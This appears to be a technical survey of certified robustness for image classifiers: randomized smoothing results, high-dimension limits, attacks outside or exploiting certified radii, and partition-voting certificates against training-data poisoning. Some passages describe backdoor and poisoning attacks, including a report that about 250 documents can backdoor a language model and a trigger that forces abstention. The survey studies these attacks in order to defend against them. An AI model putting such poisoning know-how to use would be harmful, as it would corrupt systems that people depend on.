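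### What the certificate covers

The theorem involves no chance, so the uncertainty in the guarantee comes from estimating pA by random sampling. At α = 0.001, the probability that sampling produces a radius within which g is not robust is at most one in a thousand. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, extended the theorem and had their proofs formalized in Lean, which checks every step of a proof by computer.

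*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this error rate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The objection about samples seems overstated, because when the vote is unanimous, the bound depends on the logarithm of α. Going from one error in a thousand to one in a million therefore takes only twice as many samples for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that the share of images they could certify was not very sensitive to α. But no finite number of samples brings the error rate to zero, so a user who needs certainty needs a different method. *LipNeXt* extends a deterministic approach to models with a billion parameters. Like SortNet, it is designed to limit how fast the scores can change.

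Every certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may still change its prediction when a single pixel changes, so a company that certified g but deployed f to save time would have no guarantee.

The deployed system also only approximates g, because it takes a finite vote. Cohen and colleagues' prediction algorithm answers only when one label has a statistically clear lead. With probability at least 1 − α, it either returns the label g would give or abstains. An attacker can exploit the abstentions by choosing a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the vote almost tied. The correct label still leads, so the theorem holds, but the system often abstains.

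### Results on ImageNet

Each ImageNet image in these experiments has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs in total. Within a Euclidean radius of 1, an attacker can change one value by the full 255 steps or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

The first certified ImageNet classifier, by Lécuyer and colleagues, had a certified accuracy of 16% at radius 0.5. Cohen and colleagues raised this to 49% with their larger certified radius and a base classifier trained on noisy images. Such training is necessary because an ordinary classifier is not trained on heavy noise and often mislabels noisy copies of an image. Better training methods then raised the figure to 57%.

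The next large gain came from removing the noise before classifying. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to reconstruct pictures from copies with added Gaussian noise. Smoothing adds the same kind of noise. They matched σ to the corresponding noise level in the diffusion model, cleaned each noisy copy in a single step, and gave the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem makes no assumption about f, so it still applies when f is the denoiser and classifier combined.

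The denoiser and classifier were both existing pretrained models, with 552 million and 305 million parameters. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%. Removing the noise in one step also worked better than using the many small steps that diffusion models take to generate images, probably because each extra step adds new noise and destroys information about the original.

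However, a denoiser's output can differ considerably from the original picture when the noise is heavy. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025) searched for noise that led to especially misleading denoised images and trained the classifier on those images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025) replaced the denoiser and classifier with a single network. They trained it first to give similar internal representations to versions of the same picture with different amounts of noise, and then to classify noisy pictures directly.

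| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best earlier result at each radius, 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | not given |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

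The second row gives the best figure at each radius among the earlier methods that Carlini and colleagues listed. No single classifier achieves all five figures. The figures in the other rows also come from whichever noise level works best at each radius.

The last row uses only 100 test images, so 74% could easily be 65% or 82% on a larger set, and the lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 may be due to chance. The leads at 1.5 and 3.0 are too large to be due to chance. Hedayatnia and colleagues also ran the earlier method on their own test images, with a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images, and got 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at 3.0. Under equal conditions, their improvement at these radii is therefore about six or seven points.

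Small differences between papers mean little. Later teams that reran the method of Carlini and colleagues without fine-tuning got between 61% and 64.4% at radius 0.5, but they used smaller classifiers or chose the noise levels differently.

A larger σ makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers certified accuracy at small ones. In the reruns by Sun and colleagues, σ = 0.5 gave 64.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and none at radius 2, because 10,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 3.2σ, or 1.6 in this case. Raising σ to 1 gave 24.0% at radius 2 but reduced certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 47.8%.

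Sun and colleagues let the noise level σ depend on the image. One smoothed model sets σ, a second classifies with it, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. The two failure probabilities add up, so each model is allotted half of the total permitted, α. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. The method beats an earlier one of the same type at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but a fixed σ of 0.5 is slightly better at all of those radii. Adapting σ lets a single system certify some images at radius 2 without losing much accuracy at smaller radii.

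### The number of model calls

An ordinary classifier runs once per image. Smoothing needs about 100 runs for a prediction and between 10,000 and 100,000 for a certificate. With a separate denoiser, each run involves two networks.

Prediction alone takes fairly little compute. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per image and got 65% accuracy, but it abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000. A certificate from 100,000 copies took 110 seconds per image. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026).

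Newer hardware has made certification faster, but larger models have offset some of the gain. On one modern processor, Lei and colleagues measured 3 minutes 52 seconds per certificate for Carlini and colleagues' method, with 10,000 copies. A variant that denoises in several steps and takes five votes per copy needed 52 minutes. Lei and colleagues' own base-size model needed 6 seconds because it is a single network that runs once per copy. That model certified 62.6% of images at radius 0.5.

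One way to save time is to draw fewer samples. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates that using n samples instead of infinitely many lowers certified accuracy by at most about z/√n on average, where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. That is about 1 percentage point for 100,000 samples, 3 for 10,000 and 10 for 1,000. Lei and colleagues found a smaller drop, of 0.4 to 1 point depending on the radius, when they went from 100,000 samples to 10,000.

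Another way is to predict the result of the vote. *RRISE* trains a second network to estimate the vote shares without sampling, then uses held-out examples to calibrate how much to reduce the predicted radii. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitute certificates that need less computation. Their "marginal" guarantees hold on average over inputs that resemble the calibration examples. This is weaker than the guarantee from sampling, which holds separately for each input. The difference matters for security because an attacker can choose unusual inputs.

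### Why large images are a problem

All the radii above are Euclidean. Dividing a Euclidean radius by √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, gives a guarantee in the infinity norm, because a box with that half-width fits inside the Euclidean ball with its corners on the surface.

For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers changes of 2.3/255 to every value. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius, after fine-tuning a classifier that had also been trained on other images. Exact verification certified about the same share, 66.04%, for the competition's CNN-7 at 2/255. But a guarantee at 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% at 1.75, whereas the CNN-7 with certified training reached 35.49% at 8/255.

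For ImageNet, √d is 388, and even the radius of 1.16 in the worked example covers changes of only 0.76/255, less than one brightness step. Kumar, Levine and colleagues showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that other noise distributions cannot do much better. Their argument uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all the inputs. If each input receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. An attacker who raises every input by ε moves the sum by εd, with no cancellation. The attack can therefore change the vote once ε is a small multiple of σ/√d, which shrinks as d grows.

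More generally, they considered the p-norms, a family that includes the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and the infinity norm (p = ∞). For p above 2, the largest radius certifiable from the top two vote shares shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, their upper bound on the infinity-norm radius for ImageNet is 2.3/255, about three times the radius that Gaussian noise achieves.

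*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the noise in different pixels is independent. It proves that if a noise distribution guarantees a fixed infinity-norm radius for every base classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the d input dimensions. For example, certifying a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet with pA = 0.99 and Gaussian noise would take σ = 5.2, while colour values run from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that certifying a Euclidean radius and dividing by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do.

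Cohen and colleagues had argued that σ can grow with resolution, because a larger version of the same picture repeats information across neighbouring pixels and lets a classifier average out more noise. Kumar and colleagues tested this by shrinking CIFAR-10 images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels. With light noise, the larger versions got larger certificates, even in norms with p above 2. But when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at the same σ, the Euclidean radius hardly grew, so the infinity-norm radius shrank almost as fast as the formula predicts. People usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail, which noise destroys.

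Euclidean certificates do not shrink comparably at a fixed σ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that they shrink too, citing a bound of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. But for Gaussian noise with fixed σ, that radius is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ for images of any size.

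Kumar and colleagues suggested varying the noise with the input. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) showed that this also becomes harder as d grows, because two Gaussian distributions with slightly different σ overlap less in higher dimensions. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying that σ stays constant around each image. Their method improves the trade-off between Euclidean radii but does not remove the division by √d.

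Another approach, which the bound of Kumar and colleagues does not rule out, is to collect more information about the base classifier than its vote shares under one kind of noise. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also sample from a second noise distribution. Under assumptions they describe as mild, they prove that the Euclidean radius can grow in proportion to √d, which would keep the infinity-norm radius constant. The result of Blum and colleagues covers every possible base classifier, so any method that avoids this limit has to assume something about the classifier and helps only with networks that satisfy the assumption. A 2023 survey, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, found much theory about the dimension problem but little work on solving it.

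## Which test-time attacks does such a guarantee leave open?

Exact verification and smoothing both prove that a model's answer stays the same within some distance of one input. The proof does not cover an attacker who can change the input by more than that. The distance can also be too large, so that some inputs within it have a different correct label. A model that keeps the same answer for those inputs gets them wrong.

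### Changes outside the ball

Changes that people barely notice can be very large in the usual norms. Brightening an ImageNet photograph by a tenth of the colour scale changes every value by about 25 steps out of 255, about three times the radius of 8/255 used in exact verification. The Euclidean size of that change is about 39, while the smoothing results above stop at a radius of 3. A slight rotation that moves a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values by the full 255 steps. A sticker can change every pixel it covers by any amount. An image of a new kind of object is not a small change to any image the defender has checked.

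Researchers have certified models against some of these attacks by replacing the ball with a set that matches the attack. Smoothing, for example, can use random brightness instead of random pixels. The classifier adds a single random number, with standard deviation σ, to all the colour values of a copy and then takes its vote as before. Brightening by a and then by b is the same as brightening by a + b, so an attacker who brightens the image only moves the centre of the noise. The proof for Gaussian noise then applies to the brightness, and the vote is safe for any shift below σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.2 and pA = 0.99, that is 0.47, almost half the scale. The number of pixels does not matter, because the attacker controls only one number. (This ignores values that would go below 0 or above 1.)

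Rotation is harder to certify because a computer has to interpolate between pixels when it rotates an image. Two rotations in a row therefore do not give exactly the same picture as one rotation by the combined angle, and the proof has to allow for the difference. *TSS* (2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, was the first work to certify such transformations on ImageNet. For rotations of up to 30° in either direction, its certified accuracy was 30.4%, with an error probability of 0.1%. An ordinary classifier labelled 74.4% of unaltered test images correctly. The guarantee assumes that the attacker only rotates the image, but someone who tilts a real camera may also change the perspective and the light.

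A guarantee against patches requires a different kind of vote. For example, a model can classify an image 32 pixels wide by taking one vote from each of 32 overlapping vertical strips, each 4 pixels wide. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 strips, wherever it is and whatever it shows. It can switch at most 8 votes from the leading label to another, and each switch narrows the lead by two, so a lead of more than 16 votes proves that no such patch changes the answer. Unlike smoothing with noise, this method doesn't rely on random sampling. But each vote is less accurate because it comes from a narrow strip, and the proof assumes one patch of known maximum width, even though a sticker on a road sign covers more pixels as the camera gets closer.

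Nobody has a formula for how fog or wear changes an image, but one can train a generative network G that takes an image x and a few numbers z and returns an altered image, such as the same scene in fog. Joining G to the classifier f gives one larger network, f(G(x, z)), and a verifier can try to prove that the label stays the same for every z in a small box. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a benchmark on distribution shift. Such a proof covers only the images that G can produce, and whether those resemble real fog has to be tested.

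### When the ball is too large

The opposite error occurs when the radius exceeds the smallest change that would make people relabel the image. A certificate then proves that the model gives the old label to an image that now shows something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), using MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They took a published model with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At that radius an attacker can raise black background pixels to 0.4 and lower white strokes to 0.6, which may be enough to turn a 3 into a passable 8.

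They made 100 altered digits with a program that moved each image towards the nearest training image of another digit. One author altered 50 more by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled samples of these images. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The model kept the original label on 96% of the automated images, so it matched the human labels on 63%. On the handmade images it matched them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof was correct, but the model's accuracy under attack was below 87% when judged by human labels.

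More robust networks agreed with people less often. On the automatically altered images that people had relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, while a network with a defence known for resisting large changes did so 8% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against larger and larger changes, agreement with people kept falling. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this because MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and the test set contains nothing like the altered digits. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

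By contrast, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, gave evidence that accuracy and robustness need not conflict at the usual radii on the image datasets they measured. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 54/255 apart in the infinity norm, more than three times the 16/255 at which two balls of radius 8/255 would touch. They also proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust up to r. It gives each input the label of the nearest class, and a change smaller than r cannot bring an input closer to a different class than to its own. On MNIST, however, the closest such pair is 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.4 around the two images overlap, and no classifier can be both correct and robust on both images at that radius.

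These distances are only between collected images, and the altered digits lie between those images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined this space for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their best network withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled it. By their criteria, the original class was no longer recognisable in 727 of these images. In 39% of those 727, about 280 images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

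A certificate at 8/255 would therefore require the model to give an answer that people reject on roughly 3% of CIFAR-10 test images, or 7% if unclear images are included. These percentages are rough because they come from three raters, all from the research team. They could also be too low, since the attack was designed to fool a network, not people.

On ImageNet the balls are far from too large. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) had to change images by a Euclidean distance of 30 to alter about 90% of the categories that people reported after seeing an image for a fifth of a second. That distance is ten times the largest radius in the smoothing results.

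Training against both kinds of error gives a compromise. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of an MNIST network. Each figure is the share of about 100 attack images that the network labelled correctly.

| Training | Small changes that keep the digit | Changes that alter the digit |
|---|---|---|
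| Ordinary | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of attack at once | 79.0% | 71.0% |

*Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh, 2022) reports preliminary gains against both kinds of attack from learning a better measure of distance. A perfect measure is unlikely soon. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because giving each input the label of its nearest example would then always be correct.

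### Altered images that carry a certificate

An attacker who is not confined to the ball can also obtain a certificate for the wrong label. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for images that look like the original but lie deep inside the region of another label. Their Shadow Attack allows large changes but penalises those that people would notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and shifts in colour. The result looks like a soft change in lighting. Against smoothed classifiers, the less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every validation image where the classifier did not abstain.

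| Dataset and noise level σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attack images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues state that the attack images got larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this holds only at the lowest noise level. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. They also attacked networks trained with interval bounds on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, nine small networks mislabelled and certified 33% of the attack images on average, while they correctly labelled and certified 28% of natural images.

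None of this contradicts the theorem. Suppose the original image has label A and certified radius r₁, and the altered image has label B and certified radius r₂. The certified balls around the images cannot overlap, because an input in both would have two labels. The attacker must therefore have moved the image by at least r₁ + r₂. With the average CIFAR-10 radii at σ = 0.5, that distance is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12, well outside the first ball. The certificate on the altered image is also true, since no change smaller than r₂ alters the label B.

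Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate gives only a distance to the nearest input with a different label. It doesn't show that the input is clean or the label correct. They also warn that certified radii help attackers, who can skip the region where the proof rules out success, and advise showing the radii only to trusted users. Restricting access helps only against attackers without a copy of the model, since those with a copy can compute the radii themselves.

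### Per-input and global guarantees

If 66% of 10,000 test images are correct and certified, the share for further images from the same source is probably within one percentage point of 66%. The test result does not bound this share for images from anywhere else. A verifier needs only the model and an input, so a user can still run it on each new input as it arrives. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) is therefore wrong to argue that only test inputs can have certificates. However, the user cannot check whether the label is correct.

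A model is globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. Abstention is necessary because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close. One way to achieve global robustness is to limit how fast the model's scores can change, as SortNet does, and let the model answer only if its top score leads by enough to stay highest for every input within ε.

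This check needs only one run of the network. Cullen and colleagues note that such methods can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing, although they support fewer architectures and often certify smaller radii. Building the property into the model mainly saves time, because a user can get the same property by running an ordinary verifier on every input and abstaining whenever it finds no proof. If x₁ has a certificate of radius ε, every input within ε of it has the same label, so the system returns that label or abstains.

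Neither version limits how often the system abstains, and a model that always abstains is globally robust. An attacker can therefore try to make the system abstain. Moving an image by ε can reduce its certified radius from r to r − ε, so a system that requires a radius of ε is guaranteed to still answer only if the original image had a radius of at least 2ε.

### Forcing a system to abstain

An attacker can also force abstention with a backdoor, as Lorenz and colleagues did. In their main poisoning experiment, they enlarged the MNIST training set by 1% with images that each had a white 4 × 4 square in one corner and a random label. The network could not learn a stable label for images with the square, so it gave the possible labels similar scores, and the verifier could not prove that the top label would stay on top.

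| Training method | Certified at 0.02, clean images | Certified at 0.02, images with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial | 91.5% | 15.7% |
| Certified | 97.2% | 33.8% |

On clean images, the poisoned networks were within about one point of unpoisoned ones. In a separate test with ordinary training, 1% poisoning cut the certified share of images with the square from 88.3% to 3.5%. The largest drop, 95 points, came from an attacker who controlled the training itself rather than only poisoning the data. That network still correctly labelled 98.6% of the images with the square, but the verifier certified none of them at radius 0.05.

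After the poisoning, 93.6% of the images with the square were still certified under certified training at radius 0.05. Most of those certificates must have been for wrong labels, because accuracy on such images, averaged over five radii, was only 8.8%. The attack also worked on traffic signs, where the certified share fell from 83.0% to 40.8% at radius 0.005 even with certified training.

The damage depends on what happens after the system abstains. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost per input as the cost of the model plus a times the cost of the fallback, where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. A person takes roughly 1,000 times as long as a network to classify an image. If the network takes 1 unit of time, raising a from 11.7% to 84.4%, as the poisoning did for ordinary training, raises the average from 118 units to 845. Their example is an app store that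 sends uncertified software to human reviewers. An attacker who hides the trigger in a popular code library could overwhelm the reviewers and block updates from everyone else.

Three existing backdoor defences did not solve the problem. Two look for signs of a particular target label, which this attack does not have. The third removes inactive units, but even after it removed 75% of the units in one layer, the verifier certified only 38.0% of the images with the square. Lorenz and colleagues advise designing the fallback to handle the full load and call for proofs of a limit on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain.

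### Are norm balls worth certifying?

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that pursuing robustness within norm balls may be a futile way to achieve robustness against arbitrary attacks. Cullen and colleagues worry more that someone who hears the word "guarantee" may drop other protections and end up less safe. This is a prediction, and they cite no case of it. They accept the main counterargument, that partial protection is still an improvement.

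A stronger defence of norm balls is that robustness within them is necessary for security. If an invisible change of 2/255 alters a model's answer, the model is not secure against anyone who can edit its input. This argument works only if every image in the ball keeps its correct label. That assumption is plausible for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, fails for a few per cent of images at 8/255, and fails badly for MNIST at 0.4. Meeting the condition also reduces ordinary accuracy, and Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained against changes below 0.1 on MNIST were worse than an undefended one at detecting when the digit had changed.

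Norm balls are best justified when the inputs are physical measurements. For the aircraft networks in ACAS Xu, a range around each input can represent sensor error, and an engineer can read its width from a data sheet. Photographs have no such natural radius, and text prompts have no natural small ball.

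## Can training be arranged so that a few bad examples provably cannot change a prediction?

The certificates for test-time attacks hold only for a fixed set of model weights. Someone who can add to the training data can change the weights, and a small addition may be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in a language model of any size tested. A model with 13 billion parameters was as vulnerable as one with 600 million, even though the larger model had trained on over 20 times as much data.

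One defence limits how much any single training example can influence a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote among the models. The gap in votes between the top two labels then gives a certificate of robustness to poisoning, whatever kind of model is used. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to text.

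### Splitting and voting

The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values of each image, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder to choose the part. An attacker who knows this rule can choose where a bad example lands but cannot move anyone else's examples. If examples were instead dealt out in file order, deleting the first one would shift all the others and change every part.

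The proof takes three lines:

1. Adding or removing one example changes only one part.
2. Changing one part changes only one model, which moves at most one vote.
3. Moving one vote from the leading label to another shrinks the gap between them by at most two.

Suppose that 50 models cast 32, 11 and 7 votes for three labels. The gap is 21. Ten additions or removals can at worst turn 32 against 11 into 22 against 21, so the prediction stands. An eleventh could reverse it. (If the vote is tied, the lower-numbered label wins, so an even gap sometimes certifies one change fewer.)

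The ten changes can also be altered labels, provided the rule that assigns examples to parts ignores labels, because each relabelled example then stays in its part. The same gap covers only five rewritten images, because rewriting an image amounts to a removal and an addition, which may affect two different parts.

The defender does not need to see the clean dataset, because the theorem applies to any two datasets that differ by at most ten additions and removals. If the votes on the data received are 32, 11 and 7, and the attacker made at most ten such changes, the clean data would have given the same answer.

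*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the vote also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger does not work on models trained on clean data. An image with a trigger has its own votes and its own gap, like any other input.

The second line of the proof assumes that each part fully determines its model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each part before training and fix the random seed. They also had to correct some earlier training code that rescaled images using constants computed from the whole training set, because one bad example could have influenced every model through those constants.

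### The cost in accuracy

With k parts, the certificate covers at most k/2 changes, even if all the models agree. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves each model with less data. In the table, the median budget is the number of additions and removals at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median budget |
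|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

Voting works well on handwritten digits. Models that are each right only half the time reach 93% accuracy when they vote, and half the test images have certificates against changes equal to 0.85% of the training set. Voting works less well on CIFAR-10, where nine changes are only 0.018% of the training set. Its accuracy there without an attack is also far below the 88% of De Palma's adversarially trained network, though that network had a different architecture.

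Partitioning works less well on datasets with few labels. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it as the state of the art for images but show that it fails on networks of linked items. On Cora-ML, a citation network with seven classes, splitting the labels into 281 parts leaves about four labelled items per part, too few to include every class. Even with 80 parts, accuracy falls from about 79% to about 40%. To address this, they have each model generate extra labels and links from its own part.

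### Better ways to count votes

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets larger certificates from the same data by letting the parts overlap. Instead of splitting the data into 50 parts, for example, the method divides it into 800 small pieces and copies each piece into 16 of 800 training sets. Each model still sees a fiftieth of the data on average, and a bad example still reaches a fiftieth of the models. But the certificate can now take into account how those 16 models vote. If some of them already favour the runner-up, the attacker gains nothing by changing them, so the bad example does less damage than the plain certificate assumes. Training takes 16 times as much computation.

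*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for labels that have no chance of winning. After a first round, every model votes for whichever of the top two labels it scores higher. In the example above, if five of the seven remaining models prefer the leader, the run-off is 37 to 13 and the gap grows from 21 to 24. The certificate must also cover new attacks, such as lifting two other labels above the leader in the first round or helping a third label into the run-off. Its size is the number of bad examples that the smallest successful attack needs.

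The run-off needs no extra training. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, training took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47.3 hours for finite aggregation with 16 copies. Rezaei and colleagues also tested a version that trains 16 models on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores. The methods in the three right-hand columns below all use 16 times as many models as the plain vote.

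| Dataset and parts | Changes | Plain vote | Finite aggregation | Finite aggregation and run-off | 16 models per part and run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 100 | 92.11% | 92.75% | 92.80% | 92.70% |
| | 200 | 86.45% | 87.89% | 88.09% | 88.41% |
| | 300 | 77.12% | 78.91% | 80.26% | 81.75% |
| | 400 | 61.78% | 62.42% | 65.31% | 69.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 5 | 58.07% | 60.55% | 61.71% | 61.87% |
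| | 10 | 46.44% | 48.85% | 51.18% | 52.71% |
| | 20 | 19.36% | 19.90% | 22.08% | 27.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 10 | 44.31% | 46.52% | 48.33% | 46.88% |
| | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% | 40.71% | 39.50% |
| | 50 | 13.55% | 15.79% | 20.52% | 19.83% |

The number of parts matters more than the counting method. On CIFAR-10, the plain vote with 250 parts certifies 34% of images against 20 changes, compared with 19% for 50 parts, but using 250 parts lowers ordinary accuracy by 14 points. The defender has to choose the number of parts before training, and so has to guess how many bad examples to expect.

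Rezaei and colleagues report a much higher 47.61% against 20 changes, with 50 parts and 32 models per part. This would be the best result on CIFAR-10 by a wide margin, but it needs confirmation. On traffic signs, going from 16 to 32 models per part changed every figure by less than half a point.

All these percentages assume the attacker can use the full budget on each test image separately. An attacker who has to choose one set of bad examples for all images does less harm. For a single change on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, Wang and colleagues calculated that the plain vote keeps at least 68.79% accuracy, although only 67.85% of images have individual certificates.

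### Smoothing over the labels

Some attackers can change labels but not the examples themselves, for example by marking spam as legitimate email. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) adapts randomized smoothing to this threat by adding noise to the training labels instead of the input.

Suppose that there are two labels. One flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier on the result and records its prediction for x. As with noisy images, the smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction, here over all possible random flips. If that prediction has probability p, an attacker who flips r labels beforehand cannot change it as long as

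r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, the right-hand side is 4.8, so the certificate covers four flips. Covering 100 flips at the same noise level would require the other label's probability to be below about 10⁻³⁰, which is too small to establish by training on random samples of noisy labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier, fitted by least squares to fixed features of the images. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. When the labels are flipped at random, the output becomes a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff bound limits the probability that this sum falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The certificate is therefore deterministic and doesn't require training thousands of classifiers.

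Partitioning limits how many models a bad example can affect. Label smoothing instead trains the classifier on every example but gives each label little influence. Its guarantee covers only changes to labels, and this version works only for linear classifiers.

On 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, a simple attack with at most 23 flips could change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of test images. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips.

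Levine and Feizi's own version for label attacks does better, with 392 flips on CIFAR-10 when the data is split into 1,000 parts. This threat model assumes the images are trustworthy, so the method first learns features from all of them without labels. Each model then learns a simple classifier on these features from the labels in its part. With 1,000 parts, the vote is 89.02% accurate, compared with 44.52% without the shared features.

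### Counting the flips that each model can withstand

The plain certificate assumes that a single flipped label can give the attacker full control of a model. That may be nearly true for a model trained on 50 images, but it is very pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead presents EnsembleCert, a method that takes the number of flips needed to make each model predict each label and finds the smallest total number of flips that changes the vote. This is a form of the knapsack problem that EnsembleCert solves in polynomial time.

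Suppose nine models vote 7 to 2 between two labels. An attacker has to switch three of the seven votes to change the prediction, so the plain certificate covers two flips. If switching each of the seven takes 40 flips, the attacker needs 120, and the new certificate covers 119.

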